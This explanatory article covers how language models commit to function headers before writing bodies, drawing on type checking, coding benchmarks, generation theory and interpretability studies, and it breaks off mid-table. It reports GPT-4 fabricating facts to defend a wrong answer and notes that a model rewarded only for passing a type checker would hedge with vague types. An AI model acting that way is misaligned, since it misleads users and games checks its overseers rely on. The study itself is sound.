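# Function signatures and type declarations written before the implementation in model-written code

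## What a function signature declares, and why a model writes it first

A function is a named piece of code that takes in values, works on them and usually returns a result. Programmers write it once and then call it by name from other parts of the program. Its definition opens with a signature, the line that declares the function's name, its parameters (the values it takes in) and, where the language allows, the types of the parameters and the result. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a customer record. The signature is often followed by a docstring, which describes in ordinary language what the function does. Together they make up the header. The body comes after the header and contains the statements that do the work.

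Large language models write a function from top to bottom. By the time a model starts on the body, it has already written the name, the parameters, the return type and usually the docstring. Human programmers often begin the same way, but they can go back and change the header if the body turns out differently than they expected. How many problems an early header causes depends on how much other code and how many other people rely on it, and on whether the model gets a chance to revise it.

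### Who relies on which part

A short Python function is enough to show the parts at work:

```python
def find_user(users: list[User], user_id: int) -> User:
    """Return the user whose id is user_id.

    Raises KeyError if no user matches.
    """
    for user in users:
        if user.id == user_id:
            return user
    return None
```

The function searches a list of users for the one with a given identification number. Its signature declares two parameters, a list of users and a whole number, and a return type, `User`, after the arrow. The program defines `User` elsewhere, with fields such as an id and an email address. According to the docstring, the function either returns the matching user or raises a `KeyError`, which stops the program unless the calling code handles it. The body returns the matching user if it finds one, but otherwise it returns `None`, Python's value for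 "nothing here".

Code that calls `find_user` depends on its signature, because whoever writes the call has to know the function's name, the order of its two arguments and what it returns. *Type Hints for Functions*, a teaching page from Loyola University Chicago, points out that a reader or a code editor can get this from the signature without looking at the body. The docstring covers what types express badly, such as what happens when nobody matches. Python's docstring conventions, *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), say it should document the arguments, return values, side effects, exceptions (errors the function may raise) and any restrictions on when the function can be called. The names, parameters, types and promised behaviour together make up the function's interface, which should let callers ignore the body.

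Machines can check some of this, though less than a newcomer might expect. Python does not enforce declared types when a program runs. In Loyola's example, a function that adds two numbers also accepts two pieces of text and joins them without an error. Python programmers can choose to use a separate program, called a type checker, which tests whether the code uses values as their declared types allow, without running it. *PEP 484* (van Rossum, Lehtosalo and Langa, 2014), the proposal that gave Python its standard notation for types, specifies that a type checker should compare each function's body with its declarations and may also compare calls with them. In languages like Java or Rust, the compiler makes the comparison, and a program that fails it does not run.

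Type checkers still leave gaps. A programmer can declare a value as `Any` (`any` in TypeScript), which is compatible with every other type and turns off checking for that value. By default, mypy, a widely used type checker for Python, also skips functions that have no type declarations. No ordinary type checker reads the docstring. Python stores it for other tools to display but doesn't compare it with what the body does. Goodger and van Rossum note that ignoring their docstring conventions brings at most some disapproval from other people.

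### Two faults in one function

A type checker catches only one of the two faults in `find_user`. The last line returns `None`, which contradicts the declared return type, `User`. Code Maven's tutorial *Value might be None in Python* shows mypy's response to a function with the same fault, which is declared to return a `float` but sometimes returns `None`. Mypy identifies the line and reports `Incompatible return value type (got "None", expected "float")`. For `find_user`, the message would have `"User"` in place of `"float"`.

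The docstring contains an over-promise, meaning it documents behaviour that the code does not implement, in this case a `KeyError` that the body never raises. Nobody notices as long as every search succeeds. When one fails, the caller receives `None`, and the program breaks later, possibly in another file, when a line tries to read the email address of a user who does not exist. Even if a programmer read the docstring and wrote code to catch the `KeyError`, that code would never run.

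The faults are independent. Changing the return type to `User | None`, Python's notation for "a user or nothing", removes the contradiction but leaves the docstring false. Deleting the sentence about `KeyError` corrects the docstring but doesn't resolve the contradiction.

A proper repair can start from either end of the function. One option is to change the body, replacing the last line with `raise KeyError(user_id)`. That cures both faults in one line, and callers who trusted the header have nothing to do. The other option keeps the body and corrects the header: the return type becomes `User | None`, the docstring describes the `None`, and then someone has to visit every caller. An expression like `find_user(users, 7).email` no longer passes, because mypy rejects most operations on a value that might be `None` until the code has tested for it. mypy's own documentation, in the chapter *Kinds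 of types*, recommends against return types that combine several possibilities for much this reason: each caller may have to find out what it got before it can do anything useful. (There is also a fake repair. Declaring the result as `Any` silences the checker and mends nothing.)

The better repair depends on the program. If a missing user means something has gone badly wrong, an error is right. If the function serves a sign-up form that checks whether a number is still free, a missing user is the normal case and `None` is more convenient. Programmers often learn which case applies only while writing the body or the first few calls. Mypy's manual suggests that someone prototyping a new feature might leave the types out at first and add them once the code is more stable.

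A model that writes from top to bottom, and has reached the last line of `find_user`, can still make the body match the header by writing `raise` instead of `return None`. It can't change the header, which is already written. So the order of writing does harm only when the body shows that the header was wrong.

### Why the header comes first

A typical language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. This is called left-to-right, or autoregressive, generation. The model can consult everything it has written but cannot change any of it. In *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, a survey of alternatives to this method, Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026) point out that dependencies in code also run backwards, since what a function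 body uses determines which libraries the file must import at the top. Human developers, by contrast, draft signatures, sketch implementations, add the missing imports and repeat the process. The survey's argument is about the mechanism and does not establish how often it causes problems, since a model may well anticipate the body while it writes the header.

The generation method by itself does not put the header first. Programming languages do that. In Python the signature has to precede the body, and a string counts as a docstring only if it is the first statement inside the function. C, Java, JavaScript and Rust also place the signature above the body. A model that learned from files in these languages, and writes files in them, meets the header first every time. (Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text over several steps, need not follow the order on the page.)

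How binding the header is depends on how people use the model. Commitment is the point after which later output can no longer change a token or a decision, and it comes at a different time in each of three settings.

In the simplest setup, the model produces a single uninterrupted output, which is its answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early code model Codex this way in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They let it generate until it began something new at the left margin, such as another function or class, then ran tests on what it had written. Each token is final once the model generates it, so if Codex had written the header of `find_user` itself, it would have fixed the return type before writing the loop.

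Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. In that reasoning, a model can try a signature, work through the body, notice that a search may fail and choose a different return type, all before it starts the answer. In an excerpt that OpenAI published, GPT-5.2 was working on a change to the web framework Django, and its reasoning mentioned a parameter called `edit_only` before it began the implementation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents this as a sign that the model remembered Django's release notes, so it is an imperfect example, but it shows that a model can choose an interface while reasoning. The model still writes the final answer from the header down, so it can't go back and change the signature if it finds a problem while writing the body that its reasoning missed.

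A coding agent has the most freedom to change a signature after writing it. It is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and revises its work over many steps. An agent could write `find_user` as above, run mypy, read the error and change the first line. It still generates each edit left to right, but it can revise the signature until it submits its work. Whether agents do this in practice is an empirical question, so applying results about single outputs to agents requires further evidence.

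### Benchmarks that settle the interface in advance

The best-known benchmarks for ranking models hardly test how well a model chooses interfaces, because the benchmark's designers have already chosen the interfaces.

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Codex, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The prompt contains the signature and docstring, and the model writes the body. One problem names its function `solution`, which doesn't describe what the function does (it adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list). Because the prompt supplies the name, a model's score doesn't depend on whether it would have chosen a better or worse one.

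MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, comes from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). The model gets a sentence of description and writes the whole function, including the signature, but the prompt also includes tests whose calls largely determine that signature. One problem asks for the smallest missing element in a sorted array, and its tests call `smallest_missing` with a list followed by two numbers, which the description never mentions. The model in the paper wrote a function with three parameters and could choose little beyond their names, `arr`, `n` and `m`. When the prompt included one test instead of three, the model solved only three fewer problems, from which Austin and colleagues conclude that it was mostly not using the tests to work out what the function should do. However, even one call shows the function's name and the order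 of its arguments.

A result in the same paper suggests that the interface a model is given may affect its score. Some of the crowd-sourced problems had odd signatures, such as one that takes a list and its length as separate arguments. Austin and colleagues edited a subset by hand, giving every function a standard signature and fixing vague descriptions and faulty tests. Their largest model solved 63% of 100 problems in their original form and 79% of the same problems after editing. They attributed part of the improvement to the conventional signatures, but most of the edits they examined added detail to the descriptions, so how much the signatures contributed is unknown.

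Newer benchmarks set much larger tasks but mostly still give the model a signature or interface. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) builds a method-writing test from Django's code, and its prompt includes the signature and a docstring. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) draws on three benchmarks for coding agents, SWE-bench Pro, SWE Atlas and DeepSWE, and notes that all three specify the expected interface.

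Benchmark designers have a practical reason to specify function names, because automatic tests call functions by name and a correct solution under another name fails. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, an older agent benchmark, the hidden tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, and many valid solutions crash on the import. Of the 138 problematic tasks in the audit, 35.5% had tests that required implementation details of this kind. To avoid such failures, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) states the class and function names that the tests use whenever a task calls for new ones.

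Two experiments tested models without that help. When Deng and colleagues removed the interface and the accompanying list of requirements from their tasks, GPT-5 fell from 25.9% solved to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. The missing interface accounts for only part of the drop, because the requirements also specify behaviour, including exact error messages. OpenAI recommended this benchmark but withdrew the recommendation after a review. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the review found that some tests still rejected working solutions. The second experiment is cleaner but very small. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to write a complete Python library for hiding messages in images. It scored 0.17 without a specification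 of the expected modules and packages and 0.67 with one. They attribute most of the difference to mismatched entry points and module paths.

When the interface is withheld, a model has to guess the names the test uses, and a better design with different names scores nothing, so these drops don't measure bad interface design. If a hidden test for `find_user` expects a `KeyError` when no user matches, a model that declares `User | None`, documents the `None` and returns it fails the test, even though its function is consistent. A model that receives the header in its prompt may well pass without deciding what a failed search should return.

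## What the theory of left-to-right generation predicts

Suppose a programmer asks for `find_user` without saying what should happen when nobody matches. The model then has to choose the signature itself before writing the body, which in principle need not be a handicap.

### Why an exact model loses nothing

A language model assigns a probability to every complete function it might write. The chain rule of probability splits that number into two factors, and the split works in either order:

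p(header) × p(body | header) = p(body) × p(header | body)

On the left, p(header) is the probability of the header whatever body follows, and p(body | header) is the probability of the body given that header. The right-hand side covers writing the body first and then a header to suit it. Both products equal the probability of the whole function, so an exact model, one whose conditional probabilities are all correct, produces any given function with the same probability in either order. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove this for any order of tokens. They write each conditional probability as a ratio of two joint probabilities and multiply the ratios, which cancels everything except the probability of the full text.

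Some invented numbers show what this means for `find_user`. Say that 60% of the suitable bodies raise an error when the search fails and 40% return `None`, and that every header fits its body: `User` above the bodies that raise, `User | None` above the others. A body-first model picks a raising body with probability 0.6 and then writes `User` with probability 1. A header-first model writes `User` with probability 0.6 and then a raising body with probability 1. The product is 0.6 both ways, and a mismatched pair has probability 0. The exact model never contradicts itself, because its choice of header already settles what happens when the search fails. (Real code does contain contradictions, and an exact model of real code would reproduce them at the rate at which people write them.)

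The equality holds when the model draws each token at random according to its probability. Many systems instead take the most probable token every time, and then order can matter even for an exact model. Suppose the model chooses the header and the body in one step each. The raising bodies come in three versions with probability 0.2 each, and the bodies that return `None` come in a single version with probability 0.4. If the header comes first, the model picks `User`, because the three raising versions total 0.6. If the body comes first, it picks the `None` version, because no other single body is as probable. That doesn't make `None` the better result, since it is the most probable body only because people write it in fewer ways. Searching for the most probable whole function would remove the dependence on order, but *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that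 this search can be computationally hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute.

### Where a real model can fall short

Real models can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". A program free to work in any order can pick two primes, multiply them and write the sentence around the result. A left-to-right model that has already written the product has to factor it, and for large enough numbers it fails. A docstring can create the same problem, since a model can promise a fast exact answer in one line and may then be unable to write code that delivers it.

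The difficulty can also lie in the header. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) constructs distributions in which a program can quickly score any finished text, yet no efficient left-to-right model of reasonable size can compute the right probabilities for the next symbol. The proof relies on a standard assumption of complexity theory and holds however much data and computation go into training. In code, checking that a header suits a finished body is often easier than working out which header will suit a body that hasn't been written yet. The proof concerns worst cases, though, and `find_user` presents no such difficulty. One way around this limit that the paper describes is to generate hidden text before the visible answer, which is roughly what a model does when it reasons before writing code.

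Real models also get their conditional probabilities wrong, so the joint probability they assign to a text can depend on the order in which they predict its tokens. Luo and colleagues trained 27 small models on neuroscience papers, with the text in forward, backward or a fixed scrambled order. In theory, all should have assigned the same probability to the same text. The forward and backward models nearly did, but the forward models had a small, consistent advantage that grew with model size. The scrambled models did much worse. *CONTESTS* (2024) found that every model it examined gave different joint probabilities for the same words depending on the order of estimation.

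In *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, Yao (2026) used a single diffusion language model, LLaDA-2.1-mini, to score the same 1,000 passages of web text in several orders, each confined to blocks of 32 tokens. The average log-probability per token ranged from −3.00 for left-to-right order to −3.49 for an order that deliberately took the least probable token first. A typical token was therefore about 1.6 times as probable in the best order as in the worst. Order does affect real models' predictions, but the usual order does well on ordinary prose. None of these studies compared function headers with bodies.

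A more specific worry about early tokens comes from training, in which a model predicts each token while seeing the true tokens before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that this can keep the model from learning how to make an early decision. Their test problem is a graph in which several paths lead away from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is difficult. Every later step continues the path already begun, so the model learns to copy those steps and never learns to look ahead. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, repeated the test with 2, 5 and 20 paths of five points each. Ordinary training gave accuracies of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, the same as guessing. When they inserted pieces of the later path ahead of the decision in the training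 data, accuracy rose to 1.00 on all three.

A header resembles that first step, since a model can follow a given header more easily than it can choose one. But in the graph, the model can identify the right first step only by tracing a path to its end. A request for code usually includes a good deal of information about the function, and millions of similar functions show which header fits such a request.

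### How small errors add up

Suppose, again with an invented number, that one function body in ten contradicts its header. Among ten independent functions, the probability of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Bachmann and Nagarajan make the same calculation for tokens. At an error rate of 1% per token, the probability that a 200-token text contains an error is about 0.86.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can get before the chance of finishing without an error falls to one half. That length is ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting one step right. If each function counts as one step, the limit is just under seven functions when p is 0.9 and almost 69 when p is 0.99.

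The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Errors are not independent if a model misunderstands something once and repeats the mistake throughout a file. For the same average error rate, more files would then have no contradictions and a few would have many. The assumption that nobody corrects errors is weaker when a type checker is used.

Errors can also raise the rate of later errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. To separate the effect of errors from that of length, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfect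 when the history was correct, but also got worse as the errors increased. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations: reinforcement learning trains these models to succeed at a task instead of continuing a text, and the models work out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Adding up numbers is very different from writing functions, but if the effect carries over to code, models would be more likely to write careless headers in a file that already contains them, especially if they write without reasoning first.

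### Headers that are wrong for the task

The 65% excludes cases where the header and body agree but are both wrong for the task. Suppose the sign-up form calls `find_user` to check whether a number is free. A version that declares `User`, documents a `KeyError` and raises it is consistent, and mypy accepts it, but every new customer triggers an error. If the request never mentions the form, the exact model in the example writes this version 60% of the time, whether it writes the header or the body first.

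The order starts to matter when writing the body reveals something new. Halfway through, the search may turn out to need a database connection, for which the signature has no parameter. A test run may show that a library returns an empty record where the docstring promises an error. Reasoning before writing the header can uncover a conflict already implicit in the request or the surrounding code, but it cannot reveal how a library behaves if that behavior is undocumented and nobody has run the library.

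### What to do with a header that does not fit

Suppose the model has written the header with `User` and the `KeyError`, and the sign-up form becomes relevant partway through the body. The model can then contradict the header, change the body to fit it, or start again.

If the model contradicts the header, it writes `return None`, which is the behaviour the form needs, but the declared return type is then wrong. This fault is the easiest to find because a type checker flags the line.

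The model can make the body fit the header by raising the `KeyError` after all. That is correct if other code already relies on the header, but a poor choice if the header was only a guess. Returning a blank `User` with no name or email address is worse, because it satisfies the type checker but makes the form report every number as taken.

Early chatbots had a strong tendency to make later text fit an answer they had already given. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that took several steps to answer, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, often wrongly, and then made up facts to support the answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745. When asked about these false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised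 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so ignorance does not explain those errors. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers.

Maharaj and colleagues expect the same of code, where a badly chosen function definition would "poison" everything after it. *JUMPCODER* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem inside the function body. The CodeLlama models they tested sometimes failed to declare a variable, import or helper function early on and could not go back to add it. Undefined names made up between 6.0% and 18.6% of those models' errors on HumanEval. Chen, Tian and colleagues worry more about cases where the model works around the missing line and produces code that runs but gives wrong answers, since those are harder to detect. The models are old, and the figures don't cover errors in headers because HumanEval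 supplies the header.

The remaining option is to start again. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation*, note that a left-to-right model needs an extra editing or regeneration pass before later information can change earlier code. In Python, the model can work around this by defining `find_user` again further down the file, which replaces the first definition but leaves the old code in place, where it can confuse readers.

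Checking early reduces the amount of code that has to be rewritten. If one function in ten contains a contradiction, a system that checks each function as it goes and rewrites the failures will write about 11 functions to get ten sound ones. A system that checks only the finished file, and starts the whole file over after any failure, will write about 29. A model that got everything right the first time would need no retries, but *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that this is not always possible. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, there is some efficient left-to-right model and some easily checked condition for which no efficient left-to-right model can produce exactly those texts that pass the check.

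All this checking catches contradictions. A header that is consistent with its body and wrong for the task passes every time.

### Vague declarations as insurance

A model can also write a header that almost any body will fit. In Python, a type checker accepts the return type `User | None` both for a function that returns `None` and for one that always raises an error, and it accepts `Any` for a function that returns anything. The parameters `*args` and `**kwargs` accept any additional arguments, so the body can use another input without a change to the signature. A docstring can also be vague, for example by saying that the function "handles" missing users without saying how.

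A vague return type is reasonable when the body is uncertain. Suppose in the example that a contradiction takes ten minutes to repair and that each caller spends one minute on an unnecessary test for `None`. Declaring `User` leads to a contradiction with probability 0.4, so it loses four minutes on average. Declaring `User | None` wastes a minute per caller whenever the body raises, or 0.6 minutes per caller on average. The vague declaration loses slightly less time with six callers (3.6 minutes) but more with seven (4.2 minutes). It therefore suits a small helper function better than a widely used library. This calculation includes the callers' time, so it would not apply to a model rewarded only for whether its own file passes the type checker, and that reward would favor hedging every time.

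*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a card game to show another reason why models that learn purely by prediction may be over-cautious. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners open with a heart. A model that learns from these players' games to imitate the winners will therefore open with a heart two thirds of the time. It would do better to open with a diamond, because it would then always choose two more and win. The model is over-cautious because it chooses its first move as if a random player would finish the game.

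By analogy, a model might declare a loose type because the programmers it learned from often wrote implementations that didn't match a strict one, even though its own implementation would have matched. Douglas and colleagues tested simple games, not code, so this is only a possible explanation. Finding out how often models write `any` would require counting.

### What finished code teaches

Almost all the code that models learn from is finished. A programmer may have changed a return type three times while writing the body, but the published file contains only the last version. As the blog post *Process vs. Product* puts it, the model "only sees the finished product". *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024) adds that records of how programmers edited their code are scarce. A model trained on finished files therefore learns to write function headers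 as if the body already existed.

In one respect this is just what it should learn. A finished header carries the lessons of the body beneath it. If people who search a list by id usually find out that they need to deal with a missing user, their final headers say so, and a model can pick up the habit without repeating the discovery. The chain rule requires the same thing, since p(header) has to reflect all the bodies that might follow. (David Parnas and Paul Clements recommended in 1986 that human designers, too, should present their work as though they had planned it properly from the start.)

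Cao and Vempala give this hopeful view some mathematical support. They consider tests that take a passage of training text and the next k tokens, and classify those tokens as written by a person or by the model. They prove that minimising next-token error in a large enough recurrent neural network yields a model whose output no test of limited size can distinguish from human text. Checking whether a short function's body agrees with its header could be such a test. If so, a good enough model would contradict its own headers about as rarely as the programmers it learned from. The guarantee applies only to text that follows a human-written passage, so it doesn't cover a model that is deep into a file of its own.

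One argument that finished code misleads a model is that the programmers who wrote it knew things the model does not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that watches the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it can only guess, but after opening box 1 it predicts the prize with certainty, because the prize was there every time it saw the expert open box 1. The true probability is still one half, but the model treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is.

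A guessed header can work the same way. Suppose `find_user` calls a library, and the model can't reliably predict whether the library raises an error or returns an empty record when there is no matching user. In finished code, a docstring that lists a `KeyError` is good evidence that the library raises one, because the author probably ran the code and saw it. If the model writes that docstring as a guess, it may then write a body that relies on the library to raise the error. If the library actually returns an empty record, the header and body will be consistent with each other but wrong about the library.

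Ortega and colleagues also show when no harm follows. If the relevant fact is visible, as when the library's source code is in the prompt, the model doesn't need to infer it from its own guess. And if the choice itself makes the fact true, the model is right to treat it as true. This applies to much of a header. For example, if the model writes in the header that the function raises a `KeyError`, it can make that true by writing `raise KeyError(user_id)` in the body. Habits learned from finished code should therefore work well for behaviour that the body controls, but mislead the model about libraries, stored data and what callers expect.

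Finished code also contains no examples of someone going back to fix a bad header. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences* tries to make up for the shortage of editing data by breaking finished programs into artificial sequences of edits. Those sequences show how a program could have grown step by step, but they can't include headers that its author tried and dropped, because they come from the final version.

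Douglas and colleagues prove that, in their formal setting, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes the false inferences and reduces the excessive caution. They point out that the usual methods of turning a language model into an assistant already do some of this. However, these methods may provide little useful feedback on headers, because automatic tests usually need a fixed interface. A model rewarded for passing such tests learns little about interfaces it might have chosen itself.

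## Experiments on how the header and the body shape each other

A model trained on finished files should write headers that already take account of the body to come, but the text of a header can't confirm this. If a model gives `find_user` the return type `User | None`, it may already represent a body in which the search can fail, or it may only be repeating a return type common among the lookup functions in its training data. To tell which, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity while it writes.

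The header's influence on the body is easier to study than the reverse. Researchers change a header, let the model write the body, and run the tests.

### Looking for a future token inside a model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. They say a model plans when it chooses a later token in advance and picks the tokens in between to lead to it, and improvises when it chooses each token only on reaching that token's position.

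The idea comes from an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. By default the second line ended in "rabbit", but when they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

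To search for the same thing in code, Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into components called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and the autoencoders supply 16,384 features for each. A feature counts as planning if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding.** The feature has to point to a token that the model writes later. Every feature pushes the model's internal state in a fixed direction, and researchers can work out which tokens that push makes more likely. The later token must be near the top of the list (in the top ten in the worked examples).
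- **Precursor influence.** Suppressing the feature has to change the route. The researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's direction and let the model continue. The next token must change, at least one token on the way to the later one must change, and the later token must disappear from the output.

If a feature points to a later token but has an effect only immediately before that token, it counts as improvisation.

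Testing every feature at every position would take too long, so a pipeline narrows the search. For each token, it finds a small set of features that can reproduce at least 60% of the model's original prediction with all other features set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position. The pipeline drops those that point to no later token, groups the rest by the token they point to, and suppresses each group of about 50 together at several strengths. When a group passes, the pipeline works backwards to find the position where the influence begins. Some cases get the label "can't say" because the later token already appears in the prompt or because suppression turns the output into nonsense.

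### Tetrahedral numbers and sorted digits

One of the MBPP problems asks for the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid n layers high. The prompt includes three tests, one of which expects 35 for n = 5. Gemma wrote the header, dealt with the cases where n is 1 or less, and finished with the correct formula:

```python
return (n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6
```

Nainani and colleagues examined the point just before the first bracket. They found features pointing to "2", which the model would need for the factor n + 2. With those features suppressed, the model wrote this instead:

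```python
return tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1
```

The function now calls itself with a smaller number and adds one each time, so for n = 5 it returns 5. They conclude that the model wrote the opening bracket because it was already going to write the "2".

Two details weaken this example. The paper's appendix gives the suppressed token as "1", while the main text gives it as "2". More seriously, the paper traces the plan back to the word "find" in the prompt, which asks for a function "to find the nth tetrahedral number". In a left-to-right model, the activity at a word depends only on the text up to that word. The feature at "find" can't be a plan for this formula, because "tetrahedral" comes later in the prompt. Suppressing the feature may still disrupt the formula, so features that are not plans can evidently meet both criteria.

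In a more convincing example, the task is to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, so `[1, 2, 3]` should give 321. At the first indentation after the docstring, where the body begins, a feature in layer 17 pointed to "sort". The model normally wrote `digits.sort()` and built the number from the largest digit down. When the feature was suppressed, it wrote a loop that returns the largest single digit, 3. By this position the model had read the whole request and written the header, so it had everything it needed to choose a method.

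The header stayed the same throughout. Its docstring promises the largest number that the digits can form, which was true of the original body and false of the new one. By interfering with the plan, the researchers had produced an over-promise. (The original body has a small fault too, which the tests don't catch. `digits.sort()` reorders the caller's own list, and the docstring doesn't mention that side effect.)

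Nainani and colleagues ran the pipeline on 60 MBPP tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvising. They then gave those 24 tasks to the base version, which has had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvising tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

If the base model had been equally likely to fail on any of the 24 tasks, all six failures would have been on planning tasks only about 1% of the time. But the planning tasks may simply be harder, so this doesn't show that the base model lacked planning. In some of the failures it did plan, but badly. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1). Suppressing the minus-sign feature led it to the right formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves a model's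 choice between plans rather than creating planning from nothing.

These experiments all concern planning inside function bodies, in one small model. In the printed examples, the model had already finished the header before the researchers intervened, and tests in the prompt had fixed the function's name. The distances are also short. In a third example, which sorts pairs by their second element, the planned token comes eight tokens after the one the researchers examined. The results make it plausible that a larger model could plan part of a body while it writes `-> User`, but the experiments didn't test this. A direct test would be to suppress a feature for something in the body before the model reaches the return type, and check whether the return type changes.

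### How far ahead the signals reach

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *PARASCOPES*, tried to recover whole paragraphs of prose that a model had not yet written. They decoded the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the blank line before a paragraph in two ways. First, they copied the activity into a fresh run of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and had the model generate text from there. Second, they trained a linear map from the activity to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a decoder then turned into text.

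They compared the results with the paragraph the model had actually written, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Copying the activity scored 0.43 on average, and the linear map scored 0.55. For comparison, text written with no information scored 0.20, with the paragraph's first five tokens 0.50, and with the full context 0.82. The activity at the blank line therefore gave about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens did.

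With the linear map, 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least in a related general field, but only 3% shared details and some supporting facts with the original. An attempt to decode an outline of the entire answer from its starting point did worse on details. If the same holds for code, a model about to write `find_user` might represent "search a list of users" but not yet what happens when the search fails, which the return type depends on.

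Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when information about the next paragraph appears in Gemma-2-9B, using pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. Text decoded from positions before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second topic. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They describe the model as relatively myopic. The digits example fits this pattern, since the earliest sign of "sort" came right after the docstring. But a header and its body share a subject, unlike blockchain and Mayan architecture, so planning ahead would be more useful when writing a header. Pochinkov and colleagues also acknowledge that failing to decode a plan doesn't prove that there is none.

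Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) found much longer horizons in coding agents. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, they recorded the internal activity of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, over 22,714 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. After each edit, they checked whether the program passed its tests. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the test result from the recorded activity.

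The measure for each probe is AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen passing case higher than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe for whether the current program passes the whole test suite reached 0.83. Other probes predicted whether the program would pass several steps later, and the table shows approximate results for Laguna-XS.2.

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
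|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent programs they have not yet written, up to roughly 25 steps ahead, but there are simpler explanations. A program's test result stays the same until the next edit, and the median attempt contained only two edits, so the program 25 steps later may well be the current one. Some tasks are also easier than others, and a probe that detects an easy task can predict later success without any information about the future code. Silva and colleagues trained and tested the probes on different tasks, which stops a probe from memorising particular tasks but not from learning features that easy tasks share.

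The levelling-off after 25 steps fits the second explanation, because a task's difficulty doesn't change during an attempt, whereas a plan should become less certain with distance. The probes also predict test results, not signatures. Silva and colleagues point out that the model may not use the information a probe can read.

### Removing the docstring or the name

Evidence that the header influences the body is much stronger. In *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools*, Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues (2023) tested three early tools on the 164 HumanEval problems. They gave each tool the original header, then the header without its docstring, and then the header with the function renamed `foo`. The table shows the share of problems for which each tool's code passed every test.

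| Tool | Original header | No docstring | Renamed `foo` |
|---|---|---|---|
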